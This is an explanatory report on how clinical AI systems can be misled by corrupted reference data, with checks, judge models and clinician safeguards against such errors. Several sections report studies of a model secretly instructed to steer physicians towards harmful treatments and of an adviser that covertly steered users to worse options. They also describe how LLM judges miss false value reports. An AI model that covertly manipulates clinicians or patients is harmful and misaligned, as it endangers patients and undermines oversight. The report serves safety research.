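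Developers can detect this bias by asking the model twice, with the two texts in reverse order the second time, and treating a changed answer as "don't know". They could also have software list the differences, so that the model only has to judge the changed line. The models in the test date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones may do better. The best model tested, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly for 78% of the changed doses but only 40% of the removed warnings.

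### Answering before looking

If a model answers before it sees the source, the software can compare its answer with the source's. For potassium, the software would first ask the model several times for the adult upper limit, without a lookup, and then fetch the stored limit. Suppose the model's answers lie between 5.0 and 5.1 mmol/L. The software would accept a stored limit of 5.3, because the difference is no larger than the usual difference between laboratories, but it would flag 6.5 as doubtful. If the model's answers ranged from 4 to 7, they would be too unreliable for the comparison to mean much.

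The same method works for a whole answer. If the model calls a potassium of 7.0 high both with and without the stored limit, the limit has not changed the label for this patient, even if the limit is false. If the model calls 6.4 high without the limit but normal with it, the answer depends on the source, which needs checking.

Where possible, ordinary software should make the comparison by subtracting one number from the other, because models in Jeripity Venkata's test often abandoned a right answer they had just given.

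### How Med-TrustRouter chooses an answer

When the two answers differ, the system still has to choose one. Zhang and colleagues built a program for this, Med-TrustRouter, and published it in October 2026 with the benchmark of false passages and false reasoning. It leaves the medical model unchanged and begins by collecting five candidate answers:

- the model's direct answer, from the question alone
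- its answer after reading the retrieved passage
- its answer after reviewing a supplied chain of reasoning
- the answer of a different model that checks the direct answer without seeing the evidence
- an answer for which the model writes down what it remembers, compares this with the passage and decides which to believe

Another model then labels the evidence as trustworthy, uncertain or to be rejected, and rates how relevant and complete it is, without answering the question. The program uses 53 signals, including these ratings, the agreement among the five answers and the model's confidence.

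From the signals, the program estimates how likely each candidate is to be right. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 small statistical models for each kind of candidate, on slightly different samples of questions with known answers. Let μ be the average of the 30 estimates and σ their standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty. The score of candidate *a* is its estimated gain over the direct answer minus a penalty for uncertainty:

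s(*a*) = μ(*a*) − μ(direct) − 0.25 σ(*a*)

If the judge labelled the evidence trustworthy, the program picks the higher-scoring of the two answers that use it, one from the passage and one from the reasoning. In all other cases, it picks the highest-scoring candidate if that candidate beats the direct answer's score by at least 0.02, scores at least −0.05, and has an uncertainty of no more than 0.30. If the candidate fails any of these conditions, the program keeps the direct answer.

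Suppose the direct answer has an estimated 70% chance of being right, with σ = 0.04, and the answer that compares memory with the passage has an estimated 78% chance, with σ = 0.08. Their scores are −0.01 and 0.06, so the program switches to the second answer. If σ for the second answer were 0.30, its score would fall to 0.005. Its lead of 0.015 would be too small for a switch, and the program would keep the direct answer despite its lower estimated chance of being right.

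The test covered 2,377 questions in seven sets, four with false evidence and three without. The table compares Med-TrustRouter with three earlier methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Astute RAG always compares the model's memory with the passage, InstructRAG has the model explain its use of the passages, and FaithfulRAG looks for conflicts fact by fact.

| Method | Average of seven sets | Questions with useful passages | Exam questions, false passages | Harder questions, false reasoning | Lowest of seven sets |
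|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.0% | 48% | 86% | 68% | 48.1% |
| Astute RAG | 76.3% | 55% | 91% | 65% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 78.0% | 72% | 91% | 55% | 54.6% |
| FaithfulRAG | 75.6% | 63% | 87% | 57% | 56.7% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 78.9% | 71% | 88% | 71% | 69.2% |

Astute RAG resisted false passages better than Med-TrustRouter did, but it got only 55% right when the passages were genuine and the model needed them. InstructRAG made good use of genuine passages but did badly on false reasoning. Med-TrustRouter's average is barely above InstructRAG's, and the difference could be due to chance. Med-TrustRouter's advantage is that none of its results were very bad.

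Defaulting to the direct answer did not always prevent harm. On the harder questions with false passages, the model alone answered 62 of 85 correctly. Med-TrustRouter turned eight of those into wrong answers and corrected four others, so it did slightly worse than ignoring the evidence would have. At least one of the five candidates was right for 91% of questions on average, so most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

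The program depends heavily on the judge. Without the judge's ratings, the lowest result fell from 68% to 56% in one training run. The judge was about 93% accurate at telling false evidence from genuine, but this figure may overstate its skill. The genuine passages were abstracts of published research and the false ones came from a language model, so the judge could have relied partly on style. Style would not help it detect a changed number in an otherwise genuine drug entry.

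The program makes about 5.8 model calls per question and costs an estimated $6.94 per 1,000 questions, instead of $0.87. A hospital would also need questions with known answers to train it. Defaulting to learned knowledge suits exam questions better than laboratory ranges, because the program may use a textbook figure unless the judge rates a hospital's own unusual range as trustworthy.

### A checker that the answering model never meets

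In Med-TrustRouter, the medical model reads suspect evidence for some of its candidate answers. *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (Zhang, Catalano and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach called evidence governance, which keeps suspect evidence away from the answering model altogether. Each tool result goes onto a "card" that states a finding and shows its basis, such as a quoted passage. One model, the Checker, receives the case and the cards and selects which cards to admit. A second model, the Solver, answers from the case and the admitted cards. The Checker is not told which answer the Solver favours, so it cannot select cards to support that answer.

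The argument for this separation is that a model cannot choose to ignore what it has read. The paper measures the usefulness of evidence by how much it changes the probability that the Solver gives to the right answer:

*v* = ln P(right answer | case and evidence) − ln P(right answer | case alone)

If a false card lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, *v* is −0.69, and the model would have done better without the card. A perfect gate would never do worse than admitting everything or admitting nothing, since it could always do either, but a real Checker might.

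The main experiment used 400 photographs of the back of the eye. Three tools each outlined the optic nerve and calculated a ratio that rises in glaucoma, a disease that damages the nerve. When the Solver received all three cards, its answer changed from right to wrong in 178 of the 400 cases. Its accuracy was 83% when all the cards were correct, 61% when one was wrong and below 50% when two or three were wrong. With the Checker, accuracy stayed within seven percentage points of its level without cards.

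The researchers also tested the method on children's chest X-rays and on written medical questions. The figures for the two kinds of image are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy in sick patients and the accuracy in healthy patients.

| Cards the Solver received | Glaucoma | Chest X-rays | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
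| A random selection, as many as the Checker admits | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Those the Checker admits | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

Random selection is a useful control because a filter might help just by giving the model less to read. For glaucoma, the Checker scored 10.3 points higher than admitting everything, and random selection accounts for only one of those points. For X-rays, where most cards were useful, reading fewer cards lowered the score by 1.8 points, while choosing them well raised it by 3.4. When one model called the tools, judged the results and answered in a single conversation, it scored 54.4% on glaucoma, worse than with no tools.

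The Checker still accepted about one wrong glaucoma card in five, even though it could compare each outline with the photograph. When it saw only the cards, it accepted 27% to 31% of the wrong ones. These were ordinary tool errors. A stored potassium limit has no photograph to check it against, and the patient's blood sample doesn't show where the limit should be. A card for reference data would therefore have to include something else to check, such as the version history or the same laboratory's printed range. Both models were small (Qwen3-VL-8B), so a stronger Checker might do better.

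### Models that judge another model's actions

An agent's order or answer can also be checked after it is drafted. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open models as judges of agents working in a simulated hospital record. The study made 416 faulty runs by copying 193 correct runs and inserting one error into each copy. The errors included a dose ten times too high or too low, a changed unit, the wrong patient and a skipped laboratory check.

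Ghafouri scored each judge by subtracting the share of correct runs it flagged from the share of faulty copies of those runs it flagged, because a judge that flags everything catches every error. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags both equally often scores 0. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and scored about 0 on errors that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the replies from the record, they scored 0.75.

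Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for catching false reports of clinical values by 0.18. The reasoning may have persuaded the judges to accept the false value. In nine of 40 reviewed faulty runs that judges had passed as safe, the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

A rule-based checker had different blind spots:

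| Inserted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by the average judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or low (18 runs) | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit (60) | 30% | 99% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral (60) | 0% | 95% |
| Skipped laboratory check (38) | 100% | 95% |
| False report of a value (60) | 70% | 49% |
| All eight kinds (416) | 71% | 84% |

Together, the rules and a majority vote of the judges caught 97%. Adding more judges helped much less because they tended to miss the same errors. All six combined scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

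The judges could compare the agent's actions with a correct record, but corrupted reference data remove that advantage. If a drug database gives a false maximum of 15 mg and the agent orders 15 mg, the order agrees with everything in the run. To catch the error, a judge would have to know from its own training that the true maximum is 10 mg, or look it up elsewhere.

### How many alarms would be real

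Even a good detector of false reference data would mostly raise false alarms, because corrupt entries are presumably rare. Suppose 1 lookup in 10,000 returns a corrupt value, and a detector flags 90% of corrupt values (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of true ones (its specificity). About 99% of its flags would be false alarms.

In a million lookups, 100 values are corrupt and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 true values, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. The table shows what would change that figure.

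| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree, each 90% and 99% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, while catching every corrupt value barely changes it. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain, and only 1.6% of the alarms would be real. Two language models would probably share many false alarms, since both have learned the same textbook ranges and would flag correct values from the same unusual laboratories.

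The assumed detector is better than the judges in Ghafouri's study. If 1% of runs were faulty, 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, and if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. If it performed equally well when 1 in 10,000 runs was faulty, about one warning in 300 would be real.

These calculations count lookups, but a hospital can review entries instead. If the same detector checked each entry once in a database of 20,000, two of them corrupt, it would flag about 200 true entries and probably both corrupt ones. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each flagged entry could finish in about 17 hours. The hospital could then mark the true entries as checked, and the software would not question them again until somebody changed them.

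### Warning, blocking or looking again

The right response to an alarm depends on how much would be lost by responding to a false one. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that responding to a real alarm prevents, and *c* the loss from responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. With 90 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, *H* must be more than 111 times *c*.

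Looking up the value in another source easily meets this condition, because it costs a fraction of a cent and nobody has to read anything. Blocking the answer often fails it, because blocking would withhold about 111 correct answers for every false one it stopped, and some of those patients would need urgent treatment. Showing a warning each time does less harm than blocking, but a reader who sees 111 needless warnings for every real one has little reason to keep reading them.

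A second lookup also makes the remaining alarms much more likely to be correct. Suppose the hospital keeps a separate approved copy of its ranges, which disagrees with every corrupt value but, because of delayed updates, also with 1 in 1,000 true values. Of the 10,089 alarms, the 90 real ones and about ten false ones would remain, so about nine in ten warnings to the user would be correct.

The hospital could skip the detector and compare every lookup with the approved copy. This would catch all 100 corrupt values, including the ten that the detector misses. But about 1,000 delayed updates would also raise alarms, so only 9% of the alarms would be real. It makes sense to send unexplained mismatches to the staff who maintain the data, and to interrupt a doctor or patient only when the model also flags the value.

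If a potassium result is 6.4 and the stored upper limit is 6.5, the system could report that the stored limit is out of line with usual adult limits near 5, that the approved copy gives 5.0, and that the result is therefore high and needs prompt attention. If the approved copy were unavailable, the system should still not report the result as normal. Blocking suits actions that can wait, such as a routine prescription above the usual maximum dose. The system also has to explain the block, which MedGuard failed to do.

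### Where the model knows too little

The main objection to all these methods is that a model's doubt is least reliable for rare drugs, where a lookup helps most. A model that has never learned the maximum dose of a new drug has no basis for questioning a false one. A model with outdated knowledge will doubt a correct update, and may treat a drug that regulators have since withdrawn as still approved. The potassium limit is an easy example because it is common knowledge, and doctors would probably spot that error too.

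Using the model's doubt only to trigger a check solves part of this problem. If the model learned an old maximum of 20 mg in training and the database correctly gives 40 mg, the system checks a second source, finds 40 mg there too and uses it. The outdated information leads only to one extra lookup. If the model's doubt had overridden the database, the patient would have received the old dose.

This does not help if the model uses a false value without flagging it. The software can catch some of these cases by also checking the second source when the model seems not to have learned the correct value, even if nothing looks wrong. Signs of this include giving a different maximum dose each time it is asked, or answering "I don't know". This would add checks, mostly for new and rarely used drugs, but automatic checks take few resources.

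A confident model with outdated knowledge is harder to protect. Suppose a regulator lowers a drug's maximum dose from 40 mg to 20 mg after the model is trained, and the database is updated correctly. An attacker then changes the entry back to 40 mg. Because the model recalls 40 mg on every attempt, its answers show no uncertainty and seem to confirm the false entry. Only the version history or a second source with the new limit would reveal the change.

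## What clinicians can and cannot catch

If the automatic checks miss a false limit, the clinician who reads the model's answer may still notice it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that official guidance for clinical AI regularly calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether it works. A second reader makes patients safer only if they don't fail on the same cases as the model for the same reasons. A doctor who sees only "potassium normal" will fail on the same cases, because the answer doesn't show that the model used a false limit of 6.5 mmol/L.

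### Physicians and a model told to mislead them

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians notice when a model steers them towards harm. The 225 physicians came from 42 countries and eight disciplines, and all had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with a model's help.

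Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards options that a group of experts had agreed were correct, and the other towards options they had agreed were harmful. The experiment covered 2,485 decision points where the model had a correct or harmful option to steer towards.

| Outcome | Model told to steer towards correct options | Model told to steer towards harmful options |
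|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the misleading model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and 49 reported something unusual. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

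This model was instructed to mislead, unlike an honest model that reads a false potassium limit. A misleading model can choose its arguments, change them when a doctor objects, and lead up to the harmful option over several messages. An honest model has no reason to do this. If a doctor asks which range it used, it should answer 3.5 to 6.5, and if the doctor then types in the range from the laboratory's report, it will probably correct itself. Doctors would therefore probably resist an honest model's mistakes more often.

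But an honest model's mistake could be harder to notice. A system with one false limit in its reference data gives sound answers to nearly every other question, so doctors have good reason to trust it. Its answer about the potassium also follows logically from the range it read, and a doctor who checks the source will find the same range there.

Honest advice can also be very influential. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, paired 50 specialists in statistical analysis with an AI agent. At each of four steps, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They were not doctors, and following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were reasonable. The 49% is probably too high for an honest model with false data, but the physicians'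 lack of suspicion may well carry over to such a model.

### Planted errors without persuasion

Trials that plant errors in otherwise ordinary advice are closer to the case of a false limit. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output, and they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

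Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% when some recommendations contained errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases, only three of which had errors. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the flawed ones by about 28 points.

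*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could have caught this error by looking for the test. A false reference limit is harder to catch this way because every fact about the patient is real.

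Experience helped somewhat in an older study of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

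Doctors may expect to do better than this. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Three participants admitted to a case where they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. Labelling advice as AI-written may not make doctors more careful either. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI or a human specialist had written them.

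One trial in real clinics found no sign of such influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of specialists who had help from a chatbot with the notes of those who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers looked for systematic differences between the notes, so they might have missed a few doctors accepting a few wrong statements.

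### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence from everyday care comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are not physicians but are licensed to diagnose and prescribe. They could press a button in the patient's electronic record to send the notes to GPT-4o for comment. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

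The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%). They rated 37 of these as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. The final record reflected this advice in 67 of the 115 consultations, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Clinicians did not act on it in the other 48. Only six of the 115 involved an incorrect or unsafe dose. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed.

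Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Clinicians may have followed harmful advice more because it often let them keep their own plan, whereas beneficial advice often required them to change it. When the researchers looked again at the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The ratings were also subjective, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

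GPT-4o did not look anything up in these clinics, so corrupted reference data could not have caused its errors. However, it sometimes made a similar kind of error by misjudging a measurement, such as calling a blood oxygen saturation of 95% abnormal. That value is unremarkable in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level, and a clinician who works there can recognise the false alarm from experience. False reassurance about potassium is more dangerous because a clinician who already believes the patient is well has no reason to question it.

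### Errors in drafts and notes

Clinicians also review model-drafted text, such as replies to patients, and filter out many bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used, a 60% reduction from 0.69. But the drafts they used had relatively more errors of clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. A fluent message that describes a potassium of 6.4 as normal would contain this kind of error.

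Checking a model's drafts takes effort. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), one researcher warns that doctors could end up "playing AI janitor". In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model how to change a draft was less work than editing it by hand, but it introduced errors.

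Clinicians may be better than automated reviewers at noticing missing information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of clinical notes, one of them flawed. The models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it omitted a fact. Guessing would give 50%. The paper cites a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. A drug interaction missing from reference data is probably harder to spot than a fact missing from a note, because an empty interaction list looks routine.

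### Checks a clinician can make

General advice to think harder may not help. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which medical students learned cognitive forcing, a set of habits for questioning one's first impression, but made no fewer diagnostic errors. Giving clinicians specific comparisons to make is probably better, and there are at least five they could make for a potassium of 6.4 that a model labels as normal.

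Clinicians can catch some corrupted reference ranges by reading the range as well as the flag. The word "normal" alone gives no hint of a problem, but most doctors would find "normal (3.5–6.5)" odd because they know that the upper limit for adults is about 5. A smaller error, such as an upper limit of 5.3, would not look odd to them.

The doctor can then compare the model's range with the one on the laboratory's own report. If the report gives 3.5–5.0, the doctor can spot even a small change, such as an upper limit of 5.3. This check fails if somebody has changed the laboratory's own table, because the report will then contain the false range too.

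Earlier reports from the same laboratory help in that case. If last year's report gives an upper limit of 5.0 for potassium and today's gives 5.3, the clinician has a reason to ask about the change but not proof of tampering, since the laboratory may have switched to a new method. The earlier reports also show whether the patient's own potassium has risen sharply.

The doctor should also weigh the result against the patient's condition. Kidney disease, a medicine that raises potassium, or certain ECG changes would make "normal" hard to believe. Their absence does not confirm that the result is normal, because people with dangerously high potassium often feel well. A damaged blood sample can give a falsely high result, which the doctor can rule out by repeating the test.

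Finally, the doctor can call the laboratory, or the pharmacist if the question is about a drug. A specialist can say which range the laboratory has approved and whether it changed recently. The call is useful only if the specialist relies on something other than the same false entry.

The table shows what each comparison would reveal if the clinician actually made it. The correct upper limit for potassium is again 5.0.

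| Corruption | Reading the range | Laboratory's report | Earlier reports | Patient's condition | Calling the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium limit of 6.5 in the model's source | reveals | reveals | reveals | may reveal | reveals |
| Potassium limit of 5.3 in the model's source | misses | reveals | reveals | misses | reveals |
| Newborns' potassium range given for adults in the model's source | may reveal | reveals | reveals | may reveal | reveals |
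| Vitamin D limit with the wrong unit in the model's source | may reveal | reveals | reveals | misses | reveals |
| Potassium limit of 6.5 in the laboratory's own table | reveals | misses | reveals | may reveal | reveals |
| Potassium limit of 5.3 in the laboratory's own table | misses | misses | reveals | misses | may reveal |

If the model gives a daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis, a doctor who knows the drug will notice at once, and an earlier prescription would show that the patient takes it weekly. If the interaction between fluconazole and warfarin has been deleted from the reference data, the clinician sees nothing odd, but a pharmacist who knows the interaction or uses another database could still catch the omission before the patient bleeds.

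Clinicians are most likely to make these comparisons when an answer alarms them, but the most harmful corruption produces reassuring answers. Nobody can make five comparisons for every normal result. A doctor could reasonably read the range every time, which takes a second or two, and save the phone call for a result that doesn't fit the patient or a range that doesn't match the report. A patient using a chatbot at home may have no clinician to make any of the comparisons. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary decisions in which most people called an AI adviser helpful even when it had covertly steered them towards a worse option.

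### What the screen should show

A clinician can make these comparisons only if the screen shows more than the model's conclusion. The following details would be enough for most of them:

| Detail | Example | Use to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Result and unit | 6.4 mmol/L | Confirms that the model used the right result |
| Range and patient group | 3.5–6.5, adults | Exposes an implausible limit or the wrong group |
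| Source | Hospital's table of reference intervals | Shows whom to call |
| Version | 41 | Shows whether two screens use the same table |
| Last change | Three days ago, upper limit raised from 5.0 | Gives a reason to ask why |

The last row is the most useful because only it would make a limit of 5.3 look suspicious. Ordinary software should copy all these details directly from the lookup, since a model could misstate them. The screen should also link to the laboratory's original report. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

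A serious objection to this is that showing a source can make doctors less critical. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with a model's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

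The harm appeared in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive passages at random, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

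Corrupted reference data could make this problem worse. In the experiment, no passage could support a wrong answer, but a corrupted database with an upper limit of 6.5 does support the statement that 6.4 is normal. A doctor who carefully checks the citation will find that it matches. Chanda and colleagues also hid the names of the sources, and an official name might have made the physicians even more trusting.

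The screen should therefore show something that could contradict the model, such as the previous limit or the range on the laboratory's report. Showing only what the model relied on seems to help little. Bihorac describes a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians in which biased AI predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

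### Whether more warnings would help

Doctors and pharmacists who see many needless alerts learn to dismiss them, a problem known as alert fatigue, and may then dismiss one that matters. With the 1% false-alarm rate and the rare corruption assumed earlier, a doctor who reads 50 interpreted results a day would get a false warning every other day and a real one about once a working year. Few people would still be reading the warnings carefully by the time a real one appeared.

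Specific warnings improved physicians' scores in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

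This doesn't settle the objection. Half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, so a good warning system would have had a real error to flag half the time. In a hospital, most warnings would be false unless the software first checked a second source. Six cases are also too few for anyone to tire of the warning lights.

Most of the details in the table above don't need a warning. The software can show the range and its source beside the result without interrupting anyone. Doctors will often overlook them, so the software should still interrupt when a second source confirms the conflict and the difference would change the patient's care. The message should state the conflict, for example "Range used: up to 6.5. Laboratory report: up to 5.0." A doctor can check that in seconds, whereas "This answer may be inaccurate" gives them nothing to check.

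Clinicians also have to feel free to act on their doubts. Scientific American describes a hospital where an AI-generated alert led to an order that a nurse thought was wrong for a patient with damaged kidneys. At the time, the nurse's objection came across as defiance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A saved copy of the screen, showing the reference range and its last change, would help such a doctor explain the decision.

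### When somebody suspects corruption

Doctors should attend to the patient before trying to explain a false reference limit. If a model has called a potassium of 6.4 normal, that means treating the result as high, arranging an ECG and a repeat test, and reviewing the patient's medicines.

The hospital should then stop all its systems from using the suspect source, not just the model where the doctor noticed the problem. Staff can use the laboratory's approved paper or offline copy in the meantime. They should save the false entry, the logs and any recent backups before they correct anything. Investigators had to rely on old backup tapes when they examined Boston's failed lead-testing alert. Simply retyping 5.0 would destroy evidence, and whoever made the change could make it again.

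To find the affected patients, staff need to search the period from the last version of the source they can confirm was correct until the hospital stopped using it. For a limit raised from 5.0 to 6.5, they should look for every adult potassium result above 5.0 and up to 6.5. They have to search by result because the false limit made the stored labels wrong. If the laboratory missed 40 high results a day for ten days, the list would contain about 400. Doctors should start with the highest results and with patients who have kidney disease or take medicines that raise potassium.

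Patients who typed a result into a chatbot may not be on that list, so the hospital also needs the log of the model's lookups. Doctors' memories are a poor substitute for the log, since only 15% of the specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment mentioned the agent in any answer when they explained their choices. Without good logs, a hospital may have to assume that every patient is at risk, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did for about 250,000 patients after errors in its drug data.

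Staff should also check every other entry that the same account or update changed. Someone who falsified the potassium limit may have falsified other entries, and staff may have caught that one only because it was the least plausible.

Correcting a reference limit does not correct what people and software have already written based on it. "Potassium normal" may still be in a clinic note, a discharge letter and a message to the patient. Staff should add a dated correction to each, tell the patient and anyone who received the letter, and reconsider decisions that relied on the error, such as continuing a medicine. Otherwise another doctor or a model that reads the patient's record could repeat the error.

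The clinician who noticed the problem should report it to the laboratory director or chief pharmacist and to the hospital's security team. If the false value came from a supplier, the supplier needs the exact entry, version and time to warn other customers. The hospital may also have to notify regulators, depending on the country, the product and whether anyone was harmed. Staff should report a suspicious value even if it might reflect a legitimate new range, because the laboratory can usually settle that with one phone call.
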